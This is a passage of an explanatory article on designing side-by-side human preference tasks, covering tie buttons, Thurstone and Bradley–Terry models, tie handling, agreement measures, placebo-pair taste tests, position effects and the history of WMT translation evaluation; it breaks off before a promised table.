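# Side-by-side comparison tasks for human preference judgements: answer options, tie buttons and reading instructions

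## What a side-by-side task asks, and how the answers become scores

In a side-by-side comparison, a rater sees two outputs for the same input together and judges one against the other. Many papers call this a pairwise comparison. The outputs may be two translations of a sentence, two summaries of an article, two images made from one description or two replies from a chatbot. The main alternative is pointwise rating, in which the rater scores one output at a time on a fixed scale, such as 1 to 5. Developers of AI systems use side-by-side judgements to rank systems and to train reward models. A reward model learns from human preferences to score outputs, and developers use those scores to train another model. Psychologists were already using the method in the 1920s, when they had people compare lifted weights, shades of grey and samples of handwriting in pairs, and the statistics behind today's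 chatbot rankings derive from theirs.

A single judgement, often just one click, carries little information. The conclusions a researcher can draw from thousands of judgements depend on which buttons the raters had, what instructions they received, and how the researcher handled answers where the rater picked no winner.

### The parts of a task screen

*ReFigBench* (2026) is a benchmark in which AI agents rebuild a figure from a scientific paper as an editable PowerPoint slide. Its human comparison task has nearly every part that such a task can have. Each annotator sees the original figure and two outputs, A and B, each shown as a picture of the slide with a short audit of how editable it is. The instructions tell the annotator to judge visible fidelity and editability together, and not to reward a slide that looks good because of one large pasted image. The annotator then chooses one answer: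 A is better, B is better, or tie. After choosing a tie, the annotator also marks whether both slides succeeded or both failed. Finally, the annotator writes a short reason for the answer. Annotators do not know which system made which slide.

Annotators need the input to judge which slide is better. One agent in the benchmark copied the blocks and labels of its source almost perfectly but pointed nearly every arrow the wrong way, so its slide showed the reverse of the published method. An annotator without the original figure would probably not have noticed. The audit is there for a similar reason, since a pasted screenshot and a properly built slide can look identical in a picture.

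Studies usually randomise which output appears on the left. In *Prototypicality Bias Reveals Blindspots in Multimodal Evaluation Metrics* (2026), a study of automatic measures for generated images, annotators saw a text prompt and two images in random left–right order. Some raters favour one side or whichever output comes first (a position effect, with evidence in the next section). Random ordering spreads this bias evenly over the two systems so that neither gains an advantage, but the bias remains and makes the results somewhat less precise.

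Instructions differ in how much they leave to the rater's judgement. The image study told annotators to judge only whether an image matched the prompt, so how good it looked did not count. *ReFigBench* asks for one verdict on two qualities and lets the annotator weigh them. If slide A looks closer to the original and slide B is easier to edit, two careful annotators can disagree without either being wrong. A designer can avoid this by asking several questions about the same pair. The *Pairwise Comparison Annotation* page in the manual for Potato, a tool for building comparison screens, gives an example with separate questions for fluency, relevance and overall quality. This takes more clicks per pair, and the researcher still has to decide how much each quality counts.

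Writing a comment takes the rater longer than clicking an answer, but without the comment a researcher cannot tell whether the rater voted for more accurate arrows or nicer colours.

### Four common sets of answers

| Answer set | What the rater can choose | What happens when the rater sees no winner |
|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | A or B | The rater has to guess |
| Tie option | A, B, or "same" | The rater says so, but not why |
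| Preference strength scale | "Slightly better", "much better" and so on, for each side | The rater picks the midpoint if there is one, otherwise a weak preference |
| Added answers | Any of the above, with "both are bad" or "cannot judge" | The rater can separate a close contest from two failures or from a pair beyond their competence |

Software defaults can determine which answer options a project uses. In Potato, the basic mode forces a choice between A and B unless the designer turns on the tie button. The other mode is a slider. In the manual's example, it runs from −3 ("A is much better") to 3 ("B is much better"), and its handle starts at 0, labelled "Equal". A rater therefore starts with no answer in the first mode and on a tie in the second. The tie button can be labelled "No preference", but Potato records a click on it as "tie". These answers can differ, because a rater may see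 a clear difference between two replies and still have no preference. Anyone working only from the data file will not know which wording the rater saw.

Even a clearly worded tie option can cover several situations. The image study allowed a tie when both images were similarly valid or similarly invalid, so a tie could mean two good pictures or two bad ones. *ReFigBench* has annotators record which of these they mean.

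"Both are bad" judges the quality of the outputs, not the difference between them. Two outputs can both be bad while one is clearly worse, and that preference is lost if "both are bad" is one of four buttons and the rater may press only one. "Cannot judge" is about the rater, who may not read the language of the text or may lack the expertise the question needs. Counting these answers as ties would make two outputs look similar when the rater had not managed to compare them.

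### Thurstone's account of a comparison

In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), the psychologist Louis L. Thurstone proposed a model of how people compare two things. Someone who looks at a handwriting sample forms an impression of how good it is, and that impression varies from one occasion to the next. Thurstone inferred this because the same observer gives different answers about the same pair on different occasions. He placed the impressions on a scale, where the impressions of any one item form a bell curve around a typical value. When comparing A with B, the observer forms an impression of each and chooses the item whose impression is higher on the scale at that moment.

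If the typical values lie far apart, A wins almost every time. If they lie close together, the curves overlap and the answers split. The proportion of wins therefore reveals the distance between the items, although no observer ever gave a number. In Thurstone's general form,

$$S_A - S_B = x_{AB}\sqrt{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 - 2r\sigma_A\sigma_B}$$

Here $S_A$ and $S_B$ are the typical values, $\sigma_A$ and $\sigma_B$ measure how much each impression fluctuates, and $x_{AB}$ is the point on a standard bell curve that corresponds to A's share of wins. The correlation between the two impressions, $r$, is positive if, for example, an observer in a generous mood thinks better of both samples. If a very fine sample makes its neighbour look worse, $r$ is negative, and Thurstone noted that this exaggerates the difference. His simplest case sets $r$ to zero and gives both items the same fluctuation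 $\sigma$, so the gap between the typical values is $1.414\,x_{AB}$ in units of $\sigma$. If A wins 70% of the time, $x_{AB}$ is about 0.52 and the gap is about 0.74.

Thurstone stated his law for tasks that allow no "equal" answers. He also assumed that an observer reports even the tiniest difference in the right direction, but admitted that this is probably not quite correct for very small differences, where a tie button matters most.

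A second, more worrying assumption of the law is that one observer judges the same pair many times, whereas most modern projects collect one judgement each from many people. Thurstone thought the law could safely be applied to groups for practical purposes, provided that prejudices for or against particular features did not split the group. Chatbot answers could easily cause such a split, since some people like long answers and others dislike them. A result of 50% may therefore mean that nobody can tell two outputs apart, or that people can easily tell them apart but are evenly divided over which is better.

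### The Bradley–Terry model

Most current work uses a close relative of Thurstone's law, the Bradley–Terry model. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, trace it to Ernst Zermelo, who published it in 1928 as a way to rate chess players; Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952. Every item has one score $s$, and the chance that A beats B depends only on the difference between the two scores:

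$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_A - s_B)}}$$

Equal scores give a win rate of 50%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%. The gap is the natural logarithm of the odds of winning. If A wins 70% of comparisons, the odds are 0.70 to 0.30, or 2.33, and the gap is the logarithm of 2.33, or 0.85. This is in a different unit from the 0.74 above, because the Bradley–Terry model uses a logistic curve and Thurstone's uses a normal one. In practice, as Hamilton and colleagues note, the two models usually fit the data in much the same way.

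Only the gaps between scores have meaning, so a researcher may shift and stretch the scale. *ReFigBench* sets the average score at 1,000 and multiplies the Bradley–Terry gaps by about 174, which gives scores like chess Elo ratings. A 70% win rate then becomes a lead of 147 points.

The model is useful because it can predict preferences between items that no rater has compared. Suppose A beats B 70% of the time and B beats C 70% of the time. The two score gaps add up to 1.69, so the formula predicts that A beats C about 84% of the time. A project with ten systems can therefore rank all ten even if some of the 45 possible pairs have few or no comparisons.

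That convenience rests on the strong assumption that one number per item is enough. If people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of scores can reproduce all three results. The best-fitting scores are also finite only if, however a researcher divides the items into two groups, some item in each group has beaten some item in the other. An item that has won every comparison breaks this condition, so it has no finite best-fitting score.

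### Three ways to handle a tie

The formula covers only wins and losses, not ties. Suppose raters compare A and B 100 times, and A wins 56, B wins 24 and 20 are ties.

- **Drop the ties.** A has won 56 of 80, which is 70%, and the gap is 0.85.
- **Count each tie as half a win for each side.** A now has 66 wins out of 100, and the gap shrinks to 0.66.
- **Model the tie.** The researcher replaces the formula with one that gives "tie" a probability of its own, as Roger Davidson did in 1970 (the next section takes this up).

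*Statistical Models for the Analysis of Optimization Algorithms with Benchmark Functions* (2020) mentions a fourth way of handling ties, picking a winner at random. On average this gives the same result as awarding half a win each, but it adds noise, so it seems useful only when the software can't accept half wins.

Dropping ties widens the gap whenever there is a leader, because counting them as half-wins pulls the result towards 50%. Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, measured this effect on votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors compare two chatbots. Ties were more common in close contests. The median tie rate was 11.4% among pairs of models with at least 200 decisive votes, and 21.1% among those of them whose win rate was within ten points of 50%. A tenth of pairs had a win rate within 13.3 points of 50% when ties were dropped, and within 10.5 points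 when ties counted as half-wins. Lee calculated that detecting a margin at this threshold with 90% probability would take 186 judgements with ties dropped and 300 with ties as half-wins.

Lee drops ties in the main analysis and calls this a best case. Dropping them is defensible for measuring which side people prefer when they have a preference, but it is a poor way to measure how often users would notice the improvement. *ReFigBench* counts each tie as half a win for each side, which matters a good deal because 1,280 of its 4,270 valid answers are ties. It scores ties the same way whether both sides succeed or both fail, so the distinction annotators recorded has no effect on the scores, although the benchmark reports the two counts separately.

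### How to measure agreement

Nobody can mark a preference right or wrong, so researchers check whether the judgements are consistent. *Three Psychophysical Laws* states that the proportions in Thurstone's law are proportions of similar judgements, not correct ones.

Raw agreement is the share of items on which two raters give the same answer. Its weakness is that people who press buttons at random also agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. In the notation of James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*,

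$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

where $P_o$ is the raw agreement and $P_e$ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each rater uses each answer. Perfect agreement gives 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0.

Two raters in a forced choice with both answers equally likely would agree on 50% of pairs by chance. If they actually agree on 72%, kappa is (0.72 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.44. With a tie button and all three answers equally likely, chance agreement falls to 33%, and the same 72% gives a kappa of 0.58. Raters with a tie button would need only 63% raw agreement to reach a kappa of 0.44. Raw agreement rates are therefore not directly comparable between tasks with and without a tie button.

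Real raters seldom choose "tie" a third of the time. If two raters each choose it for 10% of pairs and split the rest evenly, the same 72% agreement gives a kappa of 0.52. Raters also differ in how often they choose "tie". In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of expert aesthetic judgements, some annotators never used the tie answer and others used it for up to 25.7% of pairs. Two annotators from opposite ends of that range could agree on at most 74.3% of pairs, even if they saw every picture the same way.

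*ReFigBench* may compare an agreement rate that excludes ties with one that includes them. It reports that its automatic judge picked the same winner as the human annotator in 72.4% of cases, while two humans agreed with each other in 59.1%. The 72.4% covers only answers that named a winner, but the paper states no such restriction for the 59.1%. If the human figure includes ties, the comparison favours the judge. When ties count as a third answer, the judge's agreement with the annotator falls to between 51% and 53%, depending on how small a score difference counts as a tie, and kappa is between 0.25 and 0.28.

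Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It works with any number of raters and with missing answers, and it can count "slightly better" against "much better" as a smaller disagreement than "A" against "B". For two raters with no missing answers, alpha and kappa are usually close but not exactly equal, because kappa estimates chance agreement from each rater's own distribution of answers and alpha uses the pooled answers. James describes the two as equivalent in this case.

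Partial credit for near misses suits strength scales well, but Artstein and Poesio warn in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* that it makes the resulting number harder to interpret. The image study reports an average weighted kappa of 0.68 between its annotators. Weighted kappa penalizes small disagreements less than large ones, so this figure is not directly comparable with an unweighted kappa of 0.44.

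Self-consistency is how often one rater gives the same answer when shown the same pair again. Researchers measure it by repeating some questions within the task. *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026) repeated five questions and reported both exact matches and a weighted kappa. High self-consistency does not show that other people would agree. *Correction as Annotation* (2026), whose single author labelled a body of medieval Latin alone, claims only that one person applied the scheme consistently over time.

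Agreement can also be low when raters are careful. Suppose, as in Thurstone's account, that every rater has a 70% chance of preferring A to B, drawn independently for each judgement. Two answers about that pair then match with probability 0.7² + 0.3², or 58%, whether they come from two people or from one person twice. Agreement therefore depends heavily on which pairs the raters see. The automatic judge in *ReFigBench* matched the human choice 87.0% of the time when its own scores for the two slides differed by ten points or more, and 46.7% when they differed by less than two.

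## The "no preference" answer in taste tests and image-quality tests

Sensory scientists, who study how people perceive food and drink, can serve someone the same product twice, as if it were two products, and ask which sample is better. This check is hard to run on chatbots. Because the two samples, called a placebo pair, are identical, any pattern in the answers comes from the people and the task. Most people name a favourite even when they can answer "no preference".

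### Two samples of the same product

In *Consumers Report Preferences When They Should Not* (2003), Jeon, Kim and colleagues gave more than 2,000 consumers placebo pairs, in which the two samples are identical. Most took a version of a written test with potato chips. When the sheet had one "no preference" answer, about 30% chose it and about 70% claimed to like one sample better. Putting that answer first, second or third made no significant difference. Korean consumers chose it less often than Americans did. The results of a later test with two "no preference" answers fit badly with the natural explanation, politeness towards the experimenter, because only the Koreans who answered anonymously used those answers significantly less than Americans did.

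Hasegawa, Ishii and colleagues (2019), in *Biases in paired preference tests*, found an even larger gap between countries. They gave 96 Americans and 192 Japanese six pairs of grapefruit juice each. In three of the pairs, the two juices were identical. For these pairs, the Americans answered "no preference" 24% of the time and the Japanese 9%.

People report preferences between identical samples a little less often when they score each sample separately. In *Paired preference tests using placebo pairs and different response options* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2008), which tested chips, orange juice and cookies, a majority of consumers reported a preference between identical samples. False preferences were slightly rarer when consumers scored each sample on a nine-point liking scale, and rarest when they used a six-point scale about liking and buying. Kim and colleagues attributed this to the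 smaller number of categories, not to any change in how people thought. Someone who scored both samples at random would give equal scores one time in nine on the nine-point scale and one time in six on the six-point scale.

"False preference" may be a harsh name for some of these answers. The researchers call the samples "putatively identical" because one handful of chips can be saltier than the next, and the first sip of juice can affect how the second tastes. Some consumers may have tasted a real difference, but it had nothing to do with the product, and a company that changed its recipe because of such answers would be making a mistake.

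### The question as a hint

Asking people which sample they prefer suggests that there is something to prefer. Sensory scientists call this a hidden demand characteristic of the test. When Jeon and colleagues changed the answer sheet to offer two or three "no preference" answers instead of one, the share of people choosing any of these rose to as much as 60%.

Random answering may also explain some of that rise. People who picked an answer at random would choose "no preference" 33% of the time with one such answer on the sheet, 50% with two and 60% with three. The chip results are close to these figures. Random answering can't explain everything, since the 24% for the Americans with their juice and the 9% for the Japanese don't fit. But anyone who puts a "both are bad" button beside a tie button should expect more answers without a winner for this reason alone.

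Instructions also affect how often people choose "no preference". *Paired Preference Tests* (Sung, Lee and colleagues, 2011) describes using a placebo pair to identify consumers who avoid that answer, so that the researcher can remove them. *Paired Preference Tests with Reversed Hidden Demand Characteristics* reports that this usually leaves only about 20–35% of the sample. In that study, unusual instructions and questions reversed the pressure to name a favourite, and 80–90% of the sample remained. This does not prove that the new answers were more accurate, because instructions that discourage false preferences may also discourage people from reporting weak but real ones.

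### What forced choice does with a guess

The paired preference method from ASTM, a standards organisation, covers tests with and without a "no preference" option. It accepts random picks when people are forced to choose, and requires the analyst to handle the data differently when the option is offered.

Random picks do little harm to an average as long as they split evenly. Suppose 30% of raters see no difference and guess, while the other 70% prefer A by 70 to 30. A then gets 64% of the votes instead of 70%, so it still wins, but by a smaller margin. However, the data file doesn't record which answers were guesses.

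The bigger risk is that the guesses do not split evenly. Mantonakis, Rodero and colleagues, in *Order in Choice Effects of Serial Position on Preferences* (2009), told people they would taste different local wines made from one grape variety, but poured them the same wine each time. They then asked each person to choose one favourite, without offering a "no preference" option. Among the 32 people who tasted two samples, about 70% chose the first (22 against 10, inferred from the reported test statistic). With so few people, the true rate could be between about 51% and 82%, but an analyst who always served wine A first would have concluded that people preferred A.

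Some analysts try to estimate how much each rater guesses. Aczel, Theis and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons*, extend the Bradley–Terry model with a quality value $q$ for each rater. With probability $q$ the rater judges as the model predicts, and otherwise flips a fair coin. They tested this on forced-choice comparisons of compressed images. For raters who had not passed routine checks of eyesight and display, their method found the top system in 61% of resamples, against 24% for a similar model without rater quality. With screened raters both methods did so at least 98% of the time, so better raters helped more than better statistics. (Two of the three researchers worked for Mabyduck, a company that sells this kind of evaluation.)

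The coin in that model is fair, and the researchers note that they do not account for order effects. Randomising which side each system appears on partly makes up for this. Someone who always presses the left button then reveals no more about the two systems than a coin flip would, so the method can still give that person a low weight.

### What a tie leaves open

People who answer "no preference" may still notice a difference between the samples. Lam, King and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating preference and discrimination via tetradic preference testing*, had 90 consumers compare classic chips with lightly salted ones, and a fruit drink containing 8% sugar with one containing 7%. In two of the three procedures, people who reported no preference then had to try to tell the samples apart. Some succeeded, although a few may have done so by luck.

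Some of the same consumers also gave consistent answers within one procedure and then contradicted themselves in another. Lam and colleagues conclude that results need to be aggregated when products differ only slightly. One person's tie or preference is probably weak evidence in such a test.

Ties may be even less informative when they come from people who use them often. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, the study of expert aesthetic judgements, found that annotators with higher tie rates agreed less with the consensus, and suggests that too many ties hide real differences in quality. That is plausible, though a rater who names fewer winners also provides less information for building a ranking.

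Equal scores have a similar weakness. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) compares helpfulness scores on a five-point scale with direct preferences between the same AI responses. In 45.5% of the pairs with equal scores, annotators still showed a consistent preference for one response. False preferences between identical chips should vary from person to person unless position influences them, so consistent preferences suggest that the scale was too coarse to register a real difference.

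The number of ties can still be informative if the researcher knows how many to expect. Ennis and Ennis (2012) proposed measuring how consumers answer when the samples are identical, for each product category, and called the result an identicality norm. Suppose 45 of 100 consumers choose A, 45 choose B and 10 have no preference. A forced choice would probably have come out near 50–50, which wouldn't show whether people were indifferent or divided. But if identical samples of this product normally give 35, 35 and 30, then 10 ties is far fewer than expected. The probability of a departure this large is less than one in ten thousand by a chi-squared test. The better explanation is that people can taste the difference but disagree about which product they prefer.

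This works only with a good norm. Christensen, Ennis and colleagues (*Paired preference data with a no-preference option*, 2014) found that the test Ennis and Ennis had suggested produces too many false alarms unless the norm comes from a very large sample. A norm of 30% measured on 100 people has a margin of error of about nine points, which the test does not account for. The norm must also come from people similar to those being tested. An analyst who applied the American figure of 24% to the Japanese juice drinkers would conclude that they were divided over two cups of the same juice.

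A norm for AI text would be harder to measure, because raters would immediately notice that two replies were identical. The nearest equivalent is two replies from one system to the same prompt, but these differ in wording and sometimes in correctness, so a rater can have a good reason to prefer one.

### Two models of a tie

P. V. Rao and L. L. Kupper published a model of ties in 1967, three years before Davidson's. Both models extend the Bradley–Terry model and are easier to write with strengths than with scores. An item with score $s$ has strength $\lambda = e^s$. Without ties, A beats B with probability $\lambda_A/(\lambda_A+\lambda_B)$, so an item four times as strong as its rival, with a score 1.39 higher, wins 80% of the time.

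Rao and Kupper's model has a threshold. The rater's impression of the difference fluctuates, as in Thurstone's account, and the rater declares a tie whenever the difference feels too small:

$$P(A) = \frac{\lambda_A}{\lambda_A + \theta\lambda_B} \qquad P(B) = \frac{\lambda_B}{\theta\lambda_A + \lambda_B}$$

$$P(\text{tie}) = \frac{(\theta^2-1)\,\lambda_A\lambda_B}{(\lambda_A+\theta\lambda_B)(\theta\lambda_A+\lambda_B)}$$

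The threshold on the score scale is the logarithm of $\theta$. When $\theta = 1$ there are no ties, and a larger $\theta$ means raters need a bigger difference before they name a winner.

Davidson instead treated the tie as a third competitor, whose strength depends on the other two:

$$P(A) = \frac{\lambda_A}{D} \qquad P(B) = \frac{\lambda_B}{D} \qquad P(\text{tie}) = \frac{\nu\sqrt{\lambda_A\lambda_B}}{D}$$

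$$D = \lambda_A + \lambda_B + \nu\sqrt{\lambda_A\lambda_B}$$

Here $\nu$ sets how common ties are, and $\nu = 0$ removes them. The square root makes ties most frequent between equal items. The ratio of A's wins to B's wins is $\lambda_A/\lambda_B$ for any $\nu$.

Two equal items tie a third of the time in both models when $\theta = 2$ in Rao and Kupper's and $\nu = 1$ in Davidson's. With these settings, the models give different predictions when A is four times as strong as B ($\lambda_A = 4$ and $\lambda_B = 1$). In Davidson's model, the tie has strength $\sqrt{4 \times 1} = 2$, so A wins with probability 4/7, B wins with probability 1/7, and they tie with probability 2/7. In Rao and Kupper's model, A wins with probability 4/(4 + 2) = 2/3, B wins with probability 1/(1 + 8) = 1/9, and they tie with probability 2/9.

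| | Davidson | Rao–Kupper |
|---|---|---|
| A wins | 57% | 67% |
| B wins | 14% | 11% |
| Tie | 29% | 22% |
| Strength ratio after dropping ties (true value 4) | 4 | 6 |
| Strength ratio with ties as half-votes (true value 4) | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| Ties if A were 16 times as strong | 19% | 8% |

Without a tie button, item A would beat item B in 80 of 100 comparisons and lose the other 20. In Davidson's model, adding the button turns two sevenths of each item's wins into ties, so dropping the ties leaves A's share of the wins at 80%. In Rao and Kupper's model, wins by less than a threshold become ties. A loses about 13 of its 80 wins this way and B loses 9 of its 20, because the weaker item wins mostly by narrow margins. Dropping the ties then exaggerates A's lead.

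Half-votes err in the other direction under both models, because they give B half of the ties, which is more than B would have won without the tie button. The error is small in Rao and Kupper's model, where A would have won 60% of the ties, and large in Davidson's, where A would have won 80%.

Whether a researcher should drop ties therefore depends on how raters produce them, and data on a single pair cannot show this. Both models fit the earlier example of 56 wins, 24 losses and 20 ties exactly. Davidson's model gives a score gap of 0.85, the same as dropping the ties, while Rao and Kupper's gives 0.70, which is closer to the 0.66 from counting each tie as half a vote for each side. To tell the models apart, the researcher needs pairs with different gaps, because the two models' predictions about ties differ most when one side is much stronger. A placebo pair of identical samples fixes $\theta$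 or $\nu$ directly. If 30% of people see no winner, $\theta$ is 1.86 and $\nu$ is 0.86.

Both formulas use one value of $\theta$ or $\nu$ for everybody. The American and Japanese juice drinkers would need different values, and so would the aesthetic experts, some of whom never chose a tie.

Another shortcut in market research is to split the "no preference" votes in proportion to the votes for each product. An article in the trade magazine Quirk's lists it alongside the usual ones. In the example, the 20 ties would become 14 votes for A and 6 for B. The result is 70 to 30, the same as dropping the ties, but the sample looks like 100 decisive votes when there were only 80. The article recommends modelling three outcomes instead.

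### Narrower intervals around the wrong number

Image-quality researchers also debate the "no preference" button. Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk (2017), in *A practical guide and software for analysing pairwise comparison experiments*, tested it by simulation, where they knew the true answer. They measured quality in just-objectionable differences (JODs), where a gap of 1 JOD means that 75% of observers choose the better image. They simulated 10,000 runs of an experiment with five conditions, each 1 JOD from the next. Observers had to choose in one version, while in the other they answered "no preference" whenever the difference fell below a threshold, which varied around 0.7 JOD with a standard deviation of 0.3. Each "no preference" answer counted as half a vote for each side.

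The button made the confidence intervals narrower. It also made the overall error larger, because the estimated differences were always too small.

The intervals shrink because half-votes remove some of the random variation. When two images are equally good, observers who are forced to choose pick one at random, and 20 observers can easily split 13 to 7. The standard deviation of a single vote is 0.50. If a third of the observers answer "no preference" instead, each of them adds half a vote to each side, and the standard deviation falls to 0.41.

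The bias has the same cause as the half-vote error in the table. With a true gap of 1 JOD and a fixed threshold of 0.7, the better image wins about 58% of the time and loses 13%, and 29% of answers are ties. Splitting the ties equally gives it about 73% of the votes instead of 75%, which the scaling method converts to a gap of roughly 0.9 JOD. Most of the observers who answered "no preference" were leaning towards the better image, and the equal split ignores that leaning. Adding observers would narrow the interval around 0.9 without correcting the bias.

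Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk therefore recommend forced choice. They accept that a proper model of ties could remove the bias, but it would need extra data on how observers respond to two identical images, and their software had no such model. *A Thurstonian Model and Statistical Inference for the 2-Alternative Choice Test* (Bi, Lee and O'Mahony, 2015) had already proposed one for food. It combines answers to the real pair and a placebo pair to estimate the difference between products and the response bias simultaneously.

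The recommendation seems sound for someone who will analyse the data with half-votes and cares about the size of the gaps. It matters less to someone who needs only the order of the conditions, because shrinking every gap usually leaves the ranking unchanged. The simulation also favours forced choice, because its observers always report their impression, however faint, and never default to the first option as the wine drinkers seem to have done.

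### First, second, left and right

The evidence on position effects in human raters is mixed, even for simple products. In *First Is Best*, Carney and Banaji (2012) offered 207 people at a Boston train station two similar pieces of bubble gum, placing one on a clipboard just after the other. People who had to choose within about a second took the first piece 62% of the time, compared with 51% for people who had time to think. Another of their experiments found no sign of an order effect when 123 people saw pairs of salespeople and teams for 30 seconds each and then stated their preferences on rating scales.

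Haste may therefore be part of the explanation, which matters when a project pays raters by the answer. It does not explain the wine result, because those tasters had about 25 seconds for each glass and still favoured the first. However, they had to compare the second glass with their memory of the first, and there was no real difference between the wines. Hasegawa and colleagues found no clear position effect with grapefruit juice, but they suggest that their procedure may have been the reason and still advise balancing the order.

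The direction of the effect also changes. *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026), a comparison of preferences for text and for speech, warns of a bias towards the most recent clip in audio. Listeners cannot hear two long clips at once. Raters can look back at text on a screen, so researchers often place two texts side by side to reduce order effects, although a reader still has to start with one of them.

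Randomising the sides keeps the comparison fair, but the estimated gap between two systems is still too small. Suppose raters lean left as strongly as the wine tasters leaned towards the first glass, and A would beat B 70% of the time without that lean. Each advantage is worth 0.85 on the Bradley–Terry scale. When A is on the left, the advantages add up and A wins 84% of the time. When A is on the right, they cancel and A wins 50%. The average is 67%, which gives an estimated gap of 0.72 instead of 0.85. An analyst can correct this by adding a term for the side, as sports statisticians do for home advantage, provided the data file records which side each output was on.

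That correction fixes the scores but not the individual answers. If a rater picked the worse reply because it was on the left, the wrong label stays in the data, and a reward model will learn from it. Repeating the question with the replies on the same sides will not reveal the problem, because a rater who always presses the left button would give the same answer every time.

If the software assigned the sides at random before the raters saw them, the share of wins for the left side is enough to measure the raters' overall lean. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, every annotator chose side A more than half the time, with rates from 52.8% to 70.0%. This is evidence of a position effect only if better pictures were equally likely to appear on either side. By contrast, in *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026), people preferred the second reply almost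 exactly 50% of the time across 27,734 comparisons of chatbot replies with randomised positions. This suggests they had no overall lean only if they saw the replies in the randomised order, because shuffling the replies after the vote would also produce 50%. The AI judges in the same study did receive the replies in that order, and one of them chose the second more than 60% of the time.

There is little direct evidence on how the position of a response affects human readers of AI text. The annotators in *HelpSteer2-Preference* favoured the second response by 5.1 percentage points. The paper offers two explanations, a bias towards whatever people read last and an uneven draw that put more responses from stronger models in second place, but the figure doesn't show how much each contributed. *PARIKSHA* (2024), an evaluation of AI systems across several languages, provides a better test because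 it repeated a random 10% of the comparisons with the two responses swapped. Human verdicts stayed the same more than 90% of the time on average. The verdicts that changed include ordinary inconsistency as well as any effect of position, so position can have decided only a small share of the answers. It is not known whether this holds for tired raters or for replies several screens long.

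## Machine translation, where pairs were compared with scores

Every year, research groups submit translation systems to WMT, an evaluation that began as the Workshop on Statistical Machine Translation. People judge the output, and the organisers rank the systems. Since 2006 the organisers have moved from scores to rankings, back to scores, and then to marking errors, usually because the previous task had an obvious fault. Translation researchers have also tested the belief behind most side-by-side tasks, that comparing two things is easier and more reliable than scoring one, and their results only partly support it. People tend to agree more when they compare, but often only slightly, and comparing saves time only if there aren't too many pairs.

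### From scores to rankings

In 2006, judges gave each translation two scores from 1 to 5. Adequacy measured how much of a reference translation's meaning it conveyed, from "None" to "All". Fluency ran from "Incomprehensible" to "Flawless English". The judges had no guidance on how to measure meaning or how many grammatical errors separated one fluency level from the next. *(Meta-) Evaluation of Machine Translation* (Callison-Burch, Fordyce and colleagues, 2007) reports that many judges made up their own rules or used the scales to rank the translations against each other.

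In 2007 the organisers therefore tried asking judges to rank up to five outputs from best to worst, with ties allowed. Judges also saw the source sentence and a reference translation. On some screens they ranked translations of one highlighted phrase instead of the whole sentence. On others they still used the two five-point scales, so that the organisers could compare the methods. More than 100 people took part, including members of the competing teams, who could not judge their own systems.

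Kappa between judges was 0.25 for fluency, 0.23 for adequacy and 0.37 for ranking sentences. These figures are not directly comparable, because two judges can both prefer A to B and still give A different scores. The comparison is fairer if the scores are converted into preferences, so that a judge who gives A a 4 and B a 3 counts as preferring A. Kappa for the scores then rises to 0.28 for fluency and 0.31 for adequacy, so ranking is ahead by 0.07 to 0.09. Judges were also more consistent with themselves when ranking, at 0.62 compared with 0.54 for the converted scores.

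The scoring screens also showed up to five outputs, so judges could compare translations in both tasks. The gain therefore came from the question judges were asked rather than the layout.

Ranking a sentence took 20 seconds on average, and scoring one took 26. But the 26 seconds covered two scores, so a single score might well have been faster than a ranking. Ranking a highlighted phrase took only 11 seconds and gave the best agreement, with a kappa of 0.54, though no phrase was longer than 15 words. Callison-Burch and colleagues concluded that rankings should replace the five-point scales.

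A system's ranking score was the average number of times that judges placed it above another system. A tie therefore counted the same as a loss for both systems. In the earlier example of 56 wins for A, 24 for B and 20 ties, A would score 56% and B 24%. This penalises a system whose translations often match a competitor's, because it gets no credit for those sentences even if both translations are perfect.

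Ranking five outputs gives ten pairwise results from one screen, which makes good use of the time a judge spends reading the source, but it is a harder task. At the same workshop, David Vilar and colleagues argued for showing only two outputs at a time. According to *Manual Metrics*, an online bibliography of evaluation methods, their approach led to higher agreement both between judges and within one judge's answers.

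### Back to scores, then to errors

A ranking shows which translation is better but not whether either is any good. In 2016, WMT kept its rankings but also used direct assessment, in which a judge scores each translation from 0 to 100. *Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) describes several problems with rankings that scores avoid. Whole documents from many systems do not fit on one screen, and if judges see only some of the systems at a time, one system may face mostly strong rivals. Researchers then need a model such as Bradley–Terry to correct for this. With scores, they can take an average, provided harsh and lenient judges are spread evenly over the systems.

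Direct assessment also had problems. Song, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, note that it is reliable when each translation receives at least 15 judgements. As the systems improved, it also began to wrongly rank high-quality human translations below machine output. WMT then turned to experts and a method called Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), a change Song and colleagues date to 2021.

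In MQM, a professional translator marks each error in a translation and gives it a category, such as accuracy or fluency, and a severity. A formula turns the marks into a score. The version that Song and colleagues used subtracts 5 points for a major error, 1 for a minor one, 0.1 for a minor punctuation error, and 25 for a passage of gibberish. A perfect translation scores 0.

Two translations tie in this task when they get the same score, most often because the translator found no errors in either. The translator never declares a tie directly.

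### Ties in the checking of automatic metrics

Expert judgement is expensive, so developers mostly rely on automatic metrics, programs that score translations. WMT also runs a yearly contest for these metrics. In one common test, the organisers count how often a metric puts two translations of the same sentence in the same order as people did. They summarise the result with a version of Kendall's tau, which is based on the number of pairs in the right order minus the number in the wrong order.

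*Ties Matter* (Deutsch, Foster and Freitag, 2023) shows that the organisers kept changing how they handled ties. The table contains the formulas the paper lists and the one it proposes.

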